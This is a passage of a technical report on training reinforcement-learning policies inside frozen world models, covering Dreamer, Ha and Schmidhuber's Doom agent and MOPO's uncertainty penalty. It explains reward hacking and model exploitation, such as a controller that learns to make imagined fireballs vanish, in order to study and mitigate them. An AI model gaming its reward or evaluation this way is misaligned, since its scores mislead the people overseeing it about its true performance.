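# Freezing a pretrained world model and reward head before policy training

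## What it means to freeze a model before training a policy

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent uses rewards to learn how to act. The agent usually learns by trying actions in the real environment or in a hand-written simulator. Some agents instead practise inside a world model, which is a learned model that predicts what the environment will do next given the current state and an action. Many world models also predict reward.

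Engineers can build such an agent in stages. They first train the world model and a reward predictor on recorded data. They then freeze both, which means fixing their weights so that policy training cannot change them, and finally train the policy, the rule or network that chooses actions. David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber built the first well-known agent of this kind in *World Models* (2018). *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) used the same sequence with a two-billion-parameter video model of the game Minecraft. Its agent, Dreamer 4, learned without playing the game itself.

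Training a policy inside a frozen model avoids the practical problems of training on a physical robot, where a half-trained policy can do damage and somebody has to reset the scene and supply rewards while it learns. However, the policy gets no correction from the real environment until training is over.

### States, rewards and returns

The standard mathematical description of the task is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution over starting states, a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state after a given state and action, and a reward function that assigns a number to each state-action pair. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the current state and action. Running a policy produces a sequence of states, actions and rewards called a rollout.

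The return of a rollout is the sum of its rewards, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, illustrates discounting with a discount factor γ of 0.99, at which a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17. The effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is roughly the number of future steps that count. Dreamer 4 uses γ = 0.997, so its horizon is about 333 steps, or about 17 seconds of Minecraft at 20 actions a second.

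A value function estimates the total future reward from a state under a given policy. Training usually involves bootstrapping, in which the target for one state is the reward at that step plus the discount factor γ times the value function's own estimate for the next state. Agents that train in a world model depend heavily on the value function because their rollouts are short. Dreamer 3, the agent in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), imagined only 16 steps at a time with a γ of 0.997, so the value function had to estimate all the reward after those steps. If the predicted rewards are wrong, the value function learns those errors too.

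### Dynamics model, latent state and reward head

The dynamics model is the part of the world model that predicts the next state. For an agent that takes camera images as input, predicting whole images is wasteful, and a single image can leave out important information, such as how fast an object is moving. World models therefore usually work on a latent state, a compressed internal description of the situation. The first Dreamer agent, introduced in *Dream to Control* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2019), is a clear example of this design. One network computes the latent state from the previous latent state, the previous action and the new image. A dynamics network predicts the next latent state from the current one and an action, without using the next image. The reward head predicts the reward from a latent state.

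The reward head's output is meaningful to the extent that it matches what its training labels represent. In Dreamer 4, the labels came from event annotations in the gameplay recordings, and a label of 1 meant that the player completed a particular task at that moment. The match depends on both the head's weights and the latent states the head receives, so freezing the head's weights isn't enough to preserve it.

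### The staged procedure

With these parts in hand, the procedure runs as follows.

1. Collect data. The behaviour policy, meaning whatever policy or mixture of policies acts while the recording runs, produces sequences of observations and actions. For Dreamer 4 it was human: paid contractors played Minecraft for 2,541 hours while software logged their mouse and keyboard.
2. Fit the dynamics model. This is ordinary supervised learning, since the recording contains the right answer, namely what came next.
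3. Fit the reward head in the same way, on states that carry reward labels. Hafner and colleagues defined 20 Minecraft tasks with rewards of 0 or 1.
4. Fix the weights.
5. Train the policy on imagined rollouts. Each one starts from a recorded moment. The policy picks an action, the dynamics model predicts the next latent state, the reward head scores it, and the cycle repeats. A reinforcement learning algorithm then makes the actions that led to high returns more likely.
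6. Deploy the policy in the real environment.

Imagined return is the total reward a policy earns according to the learned models, and true return is the total it earns in the real environment. Policy training in step 5 uses only the imagined return. When the agent has no contact with the environment beyond the original dataset, the setting is offline reinforcement learning.

Methods freeze the world model at different points. Dreamer 4 keeps training its main network to predict video while it trains the reward head, then freezes the network. *Normalizing Flows are Capable World Models* (2026) describes freezing the world model earlier, for the Atari game Boxing, and then training the reward and termination heads on its features.

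Many agents keep collecting data throughout training. The first Dreamer repeatedly updates its world model on past experience, updates its policy in imagination, then runs the policy in the environment and adds the new episode to the dataset. Murphy recommends this kind of interleaving because a policy trained against a finished model may reach states for which there is no data, where the model's predictions are unreliable, and so learn the wrong thing. With interleaving, when the policy reaches a state where the model predicts too much reward, the environment's actual response enters the dataset and the next refit lowers the prediction, whereas a model frozen before policy training is not corrected this way.

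### Three things "freezing" can mean

Researchers use "fixed" and "frozen" loosely, which can mislead readers. In the first Dreamer paper, for example, Hafner and colleagues write that the world model is fixed while the agent learns behaviours, yet the model changes throughout training.

These methods prevent the policy's objective from changing the world model. Neural networks learn by following gradients, which give the direction in which to change each weight, and no gradient from the policy's objective is used to update the world model. *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (2020), on the successor agent DreamerV2, gives the same rule and explains that it keeps the policy and value gradients from changing the model's representations. There is a strong case for doing at least this much, because if policy training could alter the reward head, the easiest way to raise imagined return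 would be to raise the head's output everywhere, without changing behaviour.

Freezing can also mean giving the models no new data, though their weights can still change if training continues on the old data. One variant of Dreamer 4 fine-tunes the whole network during policy training without new data, so the policy's gradient reaches the shared weights. Hafner and colleagues report that this brings small additional benefits but requires more compute. The dynamics and reward losses have to stay on during this fine-tuning, or the network would lose its ability to predict.

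Finally, freezing can mean that the weights do not change for any reason. This is the strictest sense, and it implies the other two. "Freezing" has this meaning in the rest of the report.

Even a fully frozen model can let gradients through to the policy. Suppose a policy with weights φ outputs an action a, the dynamics model turns it into a latent state z, and the reward head turns that into a predicted reward r̂. By the chain rule,

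∂r̂/∂φ = (∂r̂/∂z) · (∂z/∂a) · (∂a/∂φ).

The first two factors come from the frozen networks. Training uses them to update the policy's parameters φ but leaves the frozen weights unchanged. The first Dreamer trains its policy this way, backpropagating through many steps at once. Each update therefore follows the slope of the reward head's output, even where that slope comes only from the head's errors. Dreamer 4 instead samples rollouts and makes an action more likely if the result beat the value function's estimate, and less likely if it didn't.

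### An example with two actions

Both kinds of update fail in the same way, as a small example shows. An agent has one state and two actions. Action A is in the data, and the reward head correctly predicts its reward of 1. Action B is not in the data, and the head predicts a reward of 3 when the true reward is 0. Supervised learning did not correct this error because it had no label for B.

Let p be the probability that the policy picks B. The imagined return is (1 − p) · 1 + p · 3 = 1 + 2p, and the true return is 1 − p. Increasing p therefore raises the imagined return but lowers the true return.

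Murphy describes a Boltzmann policy, which picks each action with probability proportional to exp(r̂/τ), where r̂ is the predicted reward. Lowering the temperature τ makes the policy follow predicted reward more closely, so this numerical example uses a lower τ to represent harder optimisation.

| Temperature τ | Probability of B | Imagined return | True return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | 0.50 | 2.00 | 0.50 |
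| 2 | 0.73 | 2.46 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 2.76 | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | 0.98 | 2.96 | 0.02 |
| 0.25 | Over 0.999 | 3.00 | 0.00 |

Further optimisation makes the policy more likely to choose B, the wrong action. An engineer watching the imagined return would see steady progress, even though a policy that copied the data and always chose A would earn a higher true return of 1. If the agent faces the same choice at every step with γ = 0.997, the totals grow by a factor of 333, so always choosing B has an imagined return of 1,000 and a true return of 0.

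If the error is reversed, so that B is truly worth 3 but the head predicts 0, the policy stays with A and earns 1, as predicted. It misses the better action but does no worse than the data. Overestimates therefore do much more harm than underestimates of the same size, because a policy that maximises predicted reward favours overestimated actions and avoids underestimated ones.

This happens even when the errors average to zero across actions. Murphy gives the general inequality, known as the optimizer's curse: E[max Xₐ] ≥ max E[Xₐ], where each Xₐ is a noisy score for an action a. Suppose ten untried actions are all worth 0, and their predictions have independent, normally distributed errors with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest prediction will be about 1.5 on average, and with a thousand actions it will be about 3.2. A policy in a world model has far more options than that, because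 it chooses whole sequences of actions.

*On Training in Imagination* (Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2026) shows when using more imagined rollouts can average out the errors. If each reward carries fresh random noise with mean zero, the policy gradient stays right on average, and more rollouts reduce the extra variance. But a systematic error in the reward biases the gradient, and more rollouts cannot remove that bias. A frozen head's error is systematic in this sense, even if it arose by chance during training, because the head returns the same 3 for B every time policy training queries it.

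### Model exploitation and reward hacking

In the example the error is in the reward head, but an error in the dynamics model could produce the same numbers. Suppose the head correctly assigns 3 to reaching a certain room, and action B really leads to a corridor worth 0. If the dynamics model predicts that B leads to the room, the imagined return is again 3 and the true return is again 0.

A policy that scores well because the learned dynamics are wrong, while it does badly in the real environment, is a case of model exploitation. Reward hacking is when a policy scores well because the reward function or reward head is wrong about what people wanted. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines the two in parallel. Write J for the expected return of a policy. Two transition models T and T′ are exploitable if there are policies π and π′ such that

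J_T(π) > J_T(π′) and J_T′(π′) > J_T′(π).

This means that replacing one transition model with the other reverses the ranking of two policies. The paper takes its definition of reward hacking from earlier work by Joar Skalse and colleagues, and that definition is the same except that it has two reward functions in place of the two transition models. The paper also gives a counterexample much like the case of A and B. When neither the rewards nor the policies depend on the state, a wrong reward function can reverse the ranking of two policies, but a wrong transition model can't, because where the agent ends up doesn't affect its reward.

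Reward hacking can result from a wrongly specified goal as well as from bad extrapolation by a learned head. In a well-known thought experiment, an agent turns the whole world into a paperclip factory because its reward counts only paperclips. Freezing makes little difference to this problem, because a head that reproduces bad labels perfectly is equally harmful whether it is frozen or keeps learning from them.

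Errors in the dynamics model and the reward head need different repairs. Timor and colleagues bound the gap between a policy's imagined and true return by a sum of two terms, one for each kind of error. A reward error of at most ε per step contributes no more than ε/(1 − γ), so at γ = 0.997 an error of 0.01 can contribute up to about 3.3. The dynamics term depends on the size of the dynamics error and on how sharply the next state, the reward and the policy respond to small changes in their inputs. More transition data shrinks the dynamics term, and more reward labels shrink the reward term. The labels typically cost more, for instance when a person has to judge each outcome. In a working agent the two errors interact, because the reward head takes as input latent states predicted by the dynamics model, and a bad prediction can be unlike any latent state the head was trained on.

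### What people dispute

Researchers disagree about how much this matters in practice and what to do about it. Some freeze the models and subtract an uncertainty penalty from the predicted reward where the model looks unreliable, and some keep the policy close to the recorded behaviour. It is unsettled how strict to be. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) notes that a tight filter discards useful imagined experience, while a loose one admits states the model cannot predict. Others would not freeze the models at all. In *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026), a fixed world model grew less accurate as the policy changed. By contrast, *Dream-MPC* (2026) reports only small differences between predicted and actual returns on a simulated swing-up task, probably because the agent planned over a short horizon. Two further questions in these disputes are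 whether a reward head with fixed weights keeps its meaning as the policy moves away from the data, and whether uncertainty measures are high at the particular errors that a policy finds.

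## The 2018 world-models agent

Many of these disputes go back to an agent from 2018. *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018), the conference version of *World Models*, trained a policy entirely inside a frozen model of the video game Doom and then ran it in the real game. Early policies scored well inside the model by exploiting its errors. Adding noise to the model's predictions reduced the problem enough for a later policy to beat the best score on the task's public leaderboard. The world model had about 6 million parameters, roughly 1/300 as many as Dreamer 4. The agent's scores are now only of historical interest, but the model's small size makes the failure easier to analyze.

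### V, M and C

The agent consists of a vision network V, a memory network M and a controller C.

V is a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress an image into a short vector and rebuild the image from it. V compresses each frame, a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels (12,288 numbers), into a latent vector z, which has 32 numbers in the car-racing task and 64 in Doom.

M predicts the next z. It is a recurrent network, which carries a hidden state h from each step to the next and so retains information about earlier frames. Its output is a probability distribution made of five bell curves, or Gaussians:

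p(zₜ₊₁ | aₜ, zₜ, hₜ) = Σₖ πₖ · N(μₖ, σₖ²)

Here aₜ is the action, μₖ and σₖ are the centre and width of component k, and the weights πₖ add up to 1. To generate a step, the program picks component k with probability πₖ and draws z from it. A mixture suits a game with sudden events, such as a monster firing, because a model that predicted the average of firing and not firing would produce a frame that never occurs in Doom.

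C, which chooses the action, is a single linear layer, aₜ = W[zₜ hₜ] + b. In Doom, its inputs are z (64 numbers), h (512) and M's internal memory (512), and its output is one number between −1 and 1. The lowest third of that range means "left", the middle third "stay" and the highest third "right". The Doom version has no bias term, so it has 64 + 512 + 512 = 1,088 weights.

| Network | Parameters, car racing | Parameters, Doom |
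|---|---|---|
| V | 4,348,547 | 4,446,915 |
| M | 422,368 | 1,678,785 |
| C | 867 | 1,088 |

Training followed the staged procedure. A random policy played 10,000 rollouts of each game. V trained on the frames, and M on the sequences of latent vectors V produced from them. The weights of both stayed fixed while C learned.

C learned by CMA-ES (Covariance-Matrix Adaptation Evolution Strategy), a search method that needs no gradients. In each generation, CMA-ES draws 64 sets of controller weights from a Gaussian distribution, plays 16 rollouts with each set and scores the set by its average total reward. It then moves and reshapes the distribution towards the best sets. *world models experiments* (2018), Ha's guide to reproducing the results, reports decent performance in Doom after about 200 generations. That is roughly 205,000 imagined games, twenty times the number of recorded ones.

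CMA-ES uses only the total score of each rollout, so C was trained without gradients from M, unlike the policy in the first Dreamer. C still learned to exploit M in Doom, so blocking gradients from the model to the policy does not prevent exploitation.

### Reward in the two experiments

The car-racing task shows a track from above, and the agent controls steering, acceleration and brake. It earns more reward for covering more track tiles in less time. V and M train without this reward, V by compressing frames and M by predicting them. C then trains in the real game, using their outputs as inputs. The full agent averaged 906 over 100 random tracks, just above the 900 that counts as solving the task. A version whose controller received only z, without M's hidden state, averaged 632.

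C learned in the real game, although people often cite its score of 906 as a success for learning in a world model. Because the real game scored every rollout, errors in M could make C's inputs less useful but could not give C false reward. M's predictions may not have mattered at all. In a replication post also titled *World Models*, Tallec and colleagues scored 860 with a trained M and 870 with an M left at its random starting weights. Their explanation is that a single frame does not show the car's speed, but even an untrained recurrent network retains some information about earlier frames.

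In car racing, V failed to reproduce some road tiles that mattered for the task, while in Doom it reproduced the brick pattern on the side walls, which was irrelevant to the task. V was trained without any reward, so nothing in its training favoured the tiles. A reward head cannot recover details that V has dropped from the latent state. Ha and Schmidhuber suggested training V together with an M that predicts reward, but noted that V might then need retraining for each new task.

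In the Doom experiment, policy training moved inside the frozen model. The scenario, called Take Cover, puts the player in a rectangular room opposite monsters that shoot fireballs. The player can only step left, step right or stay put. The reward is the number of time steps survived, up to 2,100, or about a minute of play. An average reward above 750 over 100 games counts as solving the task.

To serve as a complete environment, M needed one more output, the probability that the player dies in the next frame. Call this probability d̂ₜ. Each imagined step is worth 1 until d̂ₜ passes 50%, and then the game ends. The imagined return is therefore

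G = the first step t at which d̂ₜ > 0.5, or 2,100 if there is no such step.

The agent's "reward head" is a death classifier with a cutoff. Ha and Schmidhuber chose a cutoff over sampling deaths at random because death is unlikely at any single step and the cutoff was more stable. The random policy survived 210 steps on average, so the recordings contain roughly one death per 210 frames.

Because of the cutoff, the policy faces no penalty for a predicted risk of death below 50%. Suppose M predicts a 40% risk at three steps in a row. If the program sampled deaths at those probabilities, the player would die 78% of the time (1 − 0.6³). With the cutoff, the player always survives those steps. In principle, a controller could stay at 49% risk for the whole game and collect the full score, even if M's probabilities were all correct.

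### The fireball exploit

The failure was different in Ha and Schmidhuber's early runs. The controller moved in a way that kept the monsters inside M from firing during some rollouts, and when a fireball did start to form, the controller's movements made it disappear. Neither tactic works in real Doom.

M had learned an approximation of the game from random play, and it sometimes generated sequences that broke the game's rules. It could not keep the number of monsters right. A human player would probably treat a vanishing fireball as a glitch, but CMA-ES only compares survival times, so it favoured any controller whose movements happened to set off such glitches. Long survival also took the controller away from the data, because the recorded games averaged 210 steps with a standard deviation of 108. A controller that survives 2,000 imagined steps has lasted far longer than nearly all of them.

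The evidence points to an error in the dynamics model, M, and not in the death predictor. M predicted a room without a fireball, and the death predictor correctly classified the player as alive in that room. This is model exploitation as defined above, not reward hacking. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of surprising results from AI experiments, also groups the Doom case with exploits of flawed environments, separately from flawed objectives.

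Some doubt remains because both outputs come from the same recurrent network. A movement that puts M in an unusual hidden state could distort both the predicted frame and the predicted death, and total survival time does not show which of them went wrong. Researchers could check by decoding the imagined frames and counting how often a fireball reaches the player without ending the game. Fixing vanishing fireballs would require more recordings of fireballs in flight, while fixing missed deaths would require more examples of deaths or a different cutoff.

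### Why access to M's memory makes exploits easier

The controller applies 1,024 of its 1,088 weights to M's internal memory. Ha and Schmidhuber compare this access to letting a player see the internal state of the game engine, when an ordinary player sees only the screen.

The hidden state h contains everything M uses to set the distribution of the next frame. If a certain pattern in h makes a fireball likely at the next step, C can respond to that pattern directly, before anything shows in z. C's action then feeds into M's next update of h, which sets the distribution after that. With suitable weights, C can therefore steer h away from every pattern that leads to a fireball. Since C is linear, the search only has to find a direction in h that is associated with danger and an action that moves h the other way.

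In the real game, C still receives h, but M now computes h from real frames, and Doom's game engine determines whether a monster fires. Steering h no longer changes what happens next, so a controller that relied on it has no defence against the monsters' fire.

Withholding h from the controller would stop it from exploiting the model this way, but would also hurt its performance. In car racing, access to h raised the average score from 632 to 906 because h contains information about motion. A policy manipulates the model using largely the same information it needs to act well in the real environment.

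### Temperature

Ha and Schmidhuber's remedy was to make M more random. They used a temperature τ, a setting that Ha and Douglas Eck had introduced for a drawing program in *A Neural Representation of Sketch Drawings* (2017). It changes the sampling of z in two ways:

πₖ → πₖ^(1/τ) / Σⱼ πⱼ^(1/τ) and σₖ² → τ · σₖ².

At τ = 1, the program samples from the distribution as M learned it. A lower τ shifts weight to the most likely component and narrows every component, and the model becomes deterministic as τ approaches 0. A higher τ makes unlikely components more common and widens every component. The drawing program typically used values between 0 and 1. For Doom, Ha and Schmidhuber also used values above 1.

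A made-up example with two components shows how strongly τ affects rare events. If M assigns 95% probability to "no new fireball" and 5% to "a monster fires", the chance of firing falls to about 0.3% at τ = 0.5 and to about one in six trillion at τ = 0.1. It rises to 7% at τ = 1.15 and to 9% at τ = 1.30.

Ha and Schmidhuber trained controllers at five temperatures and tested them over 100 games of real Doom. The figures are average steps survived, with the spread between games after the ± sign.

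| Temperature τ | Inside the model | In the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
| Random policy | – | 210 ± 108 |
| Best leaderboard entry | – | 820 ± 58 |

The best-known result, at τ = 0.10, is weaker evidence of exploitation than it appears. The controller scored nearly perfectly in the model but averaged 193 in the game, below the random policy's 210. At this temperature, the monsters in the model never fire, whatever the agent does. Almost any controller therefore scores near 2,100, so CMA-ES has little to select on and returns a controller that is close to arbitrary. That would explain why it did about as well as random play. If each average comes from 100 games, the gap between the two is about 1.4 standard errors, which could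 easily be chance.

Ha and Schmidhuber call the missing fireballs mode collapse, a term that usually describes a generative model that has failed to learn some of the possible outcomes. Here M had learned about fireballs, but the low temperature kept the program from sampling them. Ellefsen, Martin and Torresen (2019) support this account in *How do Mixture Density RNNs Predict the Future?* They trained five versions of M on 2,000 random Doom episodes, generated ten imagined sequences of 1,000 steps from each, and recorded which component carried the most weight whenever a fireball appeared. Fireballs came disproportionately from one component, so a low temperature would suppress them. Their method probably overstates the effect somewhat, because for each sequence they chose the component that had produced the most fireballs and then measured its share. They trained no controller, so the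 experiment is evidence about the missing fireballs but not about the exploit.

The row for τ = 1.00 is better evidence of exploitation. Fireballs appear as often as M predicts at this setting, yet the controller survives an average of 1,145 steps in the model and 868 in the game. The interactive version of *World Models* adds that the agent still occasionally extinguishes fireballs as they form. Some of the gap could also come from M being too easy, with fireballs that are too slow or too few whatever the policy, and the averages don't separate this from exploitation.

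Above τ = 1, the controller instead does better in the game than in the model, probably because an exploit works only if the model responds predictably. Suppressing a fireball takes a particular sequence of movements that keeps h in a particular region, and random jumps in z keep pushing h out of it. An exploit that works on one lucky draw also adds little to an average over 16 rollouts. Dodging by a wide margin is more reliable under this noise, and it also works in real Doom.

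Too much noise also hurts training. Imagined fireballs move erratically and the agent sometimes dies for no visible reason, so survival depends less on the controller's actions and evolution has a weaker signal to select on. At τ = 1.30 the score in the real environment dropped to 753, barely a pass. The spread between games also fell, from 556 to 139, which Ha and Schmidhuber interpret as a less risky strategy. Someone more concerned with avoiding early deaths than with the average score might reasonably prefer that controller. Ha and Schmidhuber describe the choice of τ as a "tradeoff between realism and exploitability".

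### What noise cannot repair

Temperature changes how z is sampled but not the fixed 50% cutoff applied to the death output. If the classifier consistently missed a certain kind of death, a noisier z would vary its inputs a little but leave the mistake in place. Noise was a reasonable remedy for vanishing fireballs because that error was in the dynamics, but it helps much less with a systematic error in a reward head.

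A higher temperature also cannot produce events that M never learned, because it only changes how often the existing components are sampled and how wide they are. The same τ applies throughout the game, so it disturbs M's good predictions as much as its bad ones, and the added noise hurts the policy even where M is accurate.

A NeurIPS reviewer of the 2018 paper asked whether adding plain Gaussian noise to a deterministic network would have worked as well. The temperature table suggests that it would not, at least for fireballs. At τ = 0.10, M behaves almost like a deterministic network and the monsters stop firing, and small random shifts in z are unlikely to add up to a fireball. It is less clear whether the mixture matters for the improvement between τ = 1.00 and 1.15, because raising τ changes the mixture weights and the widths of the Gaussians together. Ellefsen and colleagues use a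 separate temperature for each, which would allow the two effects to be tested separately.

### Choosing the temperature

The scores inside the model don't help in choosing τ. They fall steadily as the temperature rises, partly because each temperature is a different game with its own difficulty, so they should not be expected to be comparable. But an engineer with only the model would have no other scores to go by, and choosing the highest would mean picking 0.10 and deploying the worst controller in the table.

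Ha and Schmidhuber chose the temperature of 1.15 by comparing scores in the real game, although C never trained there. Testing five temperatures for 100 games each took 500 real games, which is few next to the 10,000 recordings and harmless in Doom. On a physical robot, such trials could be what training in a model was meant to avoid. Picking the best of five noisy averages also inflates the reported score of 1,092 slightly, an effect called the optimizer's curse. That score comes from a single trained agent, so its ± reflects variation between games but not between training runs.

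The exact value does not seem critical. The code Ha released with the reproduction guide trains at 1.25, and its controller averages more than 900 steps in the real game, above the required 750.

The Doom agent showed that a policy is hard to judge from inside its model, and *Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality* (2026) reports the same difficulty in a battle game with ten heroes. The policy was trained in long imagined games. As its real results collapsed, neither imagined reward nor imagined deaths tracked its real wins, with correlations no larger than 0.37.

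### Collecting data again

Ha and Schmidhuber did not present one round of random data as a general recipe. They said it was enough because the tasks were simple. In a harder environment an agent reaches some places only after it has learned to act well, and random play never records them. For such tasks they proposed a loop:

1. Start M and C with random weights.
2. Run C in the real environment and save its actions and observations.
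3. Train M on the saved data, and train C inside M.
4. Return to step 2 until C can do the task.

In this version, M would predict reward as well as the next observation and the end of the game, so the reward head would learn from new data along with the dynamics.

The interactive version of *World Models* illustrates the loop with a pendulum that the agent must swing upright. Random pushes leave the pole hanging near the bottom, so after one round M predicts the upright pole badly. C still learns to swing the pole up inside M. After 20 rounds the data include many real swings, M predicts the top half of the swing more accurately, and C learns a better policy from those predictions. The first-round result is a warning because C appeared to succeed where M had the least data.

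Ha and Schmidhuber also suggested rewarding C for reaching real states that M predicts poorly, so that it would gather the data most useful for improving M. They expected storage problems, because a network as small as M might not hold everything from many rounds of data, and neural networks tend to lose old knowledge as they train on new examples.

The loop requires returning to the real environment, which offline reinforcement learning doesn't allow. Later methods for that setting penalize uncertainty instead. Ha and Schmidhuber had already expressed a reservation about relying on uncertainty, because they thought PILCO, an earlier system whose Bayesian model estimates the uncertainty of each prediction, had reduced the problem of exploitation without fully solving it.

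## Freeze the model and penalise uncertainty: MOPO and MOReL

Ha and Schmidhuber added the same noise everywhere in the model. Two later methods for offline agents are more selective. They keep the model frozen, estimate how wrong it could be at each state and action, and lower the reward where the possible error is large. *MOPO* (Yu, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) subtracts a penalty that grows with the estimated error. *MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) stops the imagined rollout and assigns a low reward as soon as the policy reaches a state and action where the estimated error is too large. Both apply pessimism, the principle of assuming low value unless the data show otherwise.

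In the two-action example, harder optimisation made the policy worse because the imagined return could exceed the true return. Suppose an engineer could instead compute a lower bound on every policy's true return. A policy with a lower bound of 500 would then earn at least 500 in the real environment, however long the optimiser had searched for it. The optimizer's curse would do no harm, because it depends on overestimates. Freezing the model helps because the engineer has to establish the size of its errors only once, and can then run any reinforcement learning algorithm against it for as long as the lower bound keeps rising.

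### From a wrong prediction to a wrong return

Yu and colleagues start with an exact formula for the gap between imagined and true return. We assume at first that the reward function is known and only the dynamics are learned. T is the real dynamics and T̂ the learned dynamics. J(π) is the true expected return of a policy π, Ĵ(π) is its imagined return, and V(s) is the value of state s under π in the real environment.

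Consider a mixed rollout in which the first j steps follow the learned model and all later steps follow the real environment. Call its expected return Wⱼ. Then W₀ is the true return, and as j grows Wⱼ approaches the imagined return. The rollouts behind Wⱼ and Wⱼ₊₁ share their first j transitions. At the next transition one of them takes its state from T and the other from T̂, and after that both continue in the real environment. The whole difference between them therefore comes from a single transition:

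Wⱼ₊₁ − Wⱼ = γʲ⁺¹ · E[G(sⱼ, aⱼ)]

G(s, a) = (average of V over next states from T̂) − (average of V over next states from T)

G measures how much more valuable the predicted next state is than the real one. In the corridor example from the first section, the model predicts a room worth 3 where the agent really reaches a corridor worth 0, so G is 3 for that action. Adding up the differences for j = 0, 1, 2 and so on cancels every intermediate W, which is why Yu and colleagues call the result the telescoping lemma:

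Ĵ(π) − J(π) = Σⱼ γʲ⁺¹ · E[G(sⱼ, aⱼ)]

This sum is over the states and actions that π visits inside the learned model. A model that is accurate on the recorded data can therefore still give a badly wrong estimate of a policy's return, if the policy mostly visits other states and actions in the model. A wrong prediction adds no error to the estimate when the predicted and real next states are equally valuable, as when the model misdraws a brick on the side walls in Doom.

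The agent cannot compute G, because V depends on the real environment. It can only bound it. If rewards lie between 0 and r_max, then V lies between 0 and r_max/(1 − γ), and

|G(s, a)| ≤ r_max/(1 − γ) · D(s, a),

where D is the total variation distance between the two predictions, meaning the largest difference in the probability they give to any event. It is 0 for a perfect model and 1 for one that is entirely wrong. Yu and colleagues also give a version for the case where V changes smoothly from state to state. There the error depends on how far the predicted state lies from the real one, so a near miss costs little. They generally prefer the first version, because bounded rewards are a mild assumption, whereas nobody can usually check the smoothness of V from recorded data.

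### The penalised reward and Theorem 4.4

Suppose the agent has a function u(s, a) that is at least as large as the model's error D(s, a) at every state and action. MOPO replaces the reward r with

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λ · u(s, a),

where λ is γ times the multiplier in the bound on G. It then trains the policy on r̃ inside the frozen model. By the telescoping lemma, the imagined return can exceed the true return by at most the discounted sum of λu, and the penalty subtracts exactly that sum. The penalised return J̃(π) is therefore never higher than the true return J(π), for any policy π.

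A lower bound is easy to get by itself, since subtracting a million from every reward would also produce one. Theorem 4.4 in the MOPO paper limits how much the penalty can cost. Let ε(π) be the discounted sum of u along the imagined rollouts of π, and let π̂ be the policy with the highest penalised return. For any other policy π,

J(π̂) ≥ J̃(π̂) ≥ J̃(π) = Ĵ(π) − λε(π) ≥ J(π) − 2λε(π).

The first step uses the lower bound. The second holds because π̂ has the highest penalised return. The equality writes out the penalty, and the last step allows for a model that underestimates π by as much as λε(π). An alternative policy can thus lose λε(π) twice, once to the penalty and once to an unlucky model error. Because π can be any policy, the result is

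J(π̂) ≥ max over π of [J(π) − 2λε(π)].

If π is the behaviour policy, ε should be small because the model learned from that policy's data, so π̂ should do about as well as the data or better. If π is the best possible policy, the theorem limits how far π̂ falls short of it, and the shortfall is small if the best policy stays where the model is accurate. The maximisation trades off extra return against extra risk, so nobody has to decide beforehand how far the agent may stray from the data.

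The guarantee requires u to be large enough everywhere, not just on average. Policy training searches for high values of r̃, so it can steer the policy into a single region where the predicted reward is too high and u is too low, even if u is sound elsewhere. Using MOPO therefore requires trusting the estimate of the model's errors instead of its predictions.

### The two actions with a penalty

In the two-action example, the reward head correctly predicts 1 for action A but predicts 3 for action B, whose true reward is 0. Suppose u is 0.1 for A, which is in the data, and 2 for B, which is not.

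| λ | Penalised reward for A | Penalised reward for B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 3.00 | B |
| 1 | 0.90 | 1.00 | B |
| 1.5 | 0.85 | 0.00 | A |
| 5 | 0.50 | −7.00 | A |

At λ = 1 the agent still makes the wrong choice. The head overestimates B by 3 but the penalty on B is only 2, so the penalised reward is 1 too high and the lower bound fails. At λ = 1.5 the penalty equals the error and the bound holds. The agent switches to the right choice earlier, at about λ = 1.05, so it can choose well even when the penalty is too small for the theorem to apply.

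If u were 0.1 for B as well, no value of λ would help, since the penalty would lower both actions equally.

The penalty can also make the agent reject a better action. If B's true reward were 3, an agent with λ = 1.5 would still choose A and give up two thirds of the available reward. Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, studied this problem in a bandit, a task with two slot-machine arms. Their data covered only one arm, which gave a reward half the time, and the predictions of their reward-model ensemble differed about ten times as much for the other. With a large enough λ, the agent always pulled the familiar arm, even when the other was better. They also trained an agent without a penalty to do well on average across the ensemble. When deployed, it tried the unseen arm briefly, then settled on the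 better one. It lost a little reward when the unseen arm was worse and gained much more when that arm was better. Such an agent has to remember its own results during deployment, and a few bad trials have to be acceptable.

### From the theorem to a working agent

MOPO adds its penalty to an offline version of model-based policy optimisation (MBPO), an algorithm that Michael Janner and colleagues introduced in 2019 for agents that keep collecting data.

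1. Train seven networks separately on the recorded data and keep the five that best predict 1,000 held-out transitions. Each network outputs a Gaussian distribution, with a mean and a spread, over the next state and the reward together.
2. Pick a recorded state and run the current policy from it inside the model. The rollouts last one or five steps in the main benchmark, and at each step the program picks one of the five networks at random.
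3. Subtract the penalty from each predicted reward and store the imagined steps.
4. Update the policy with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm that trains a policy together with a value function, on batches of 5% recorded and 95% imagined steps.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4. The networks do not change again.

Without the subtraction in step 3, the algorithm is essentially MBPO, so MBPO serves as the unpenalised baseline. MBPO already limits exploitation somewhat, because its short rollouts from recorded states give errors little time to build up.

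No one knows how to compute a u that meets the theorem's condition for a neural network. MOPO uses a heuristic instead, the largest standard deviation that any of the five networks predicts:

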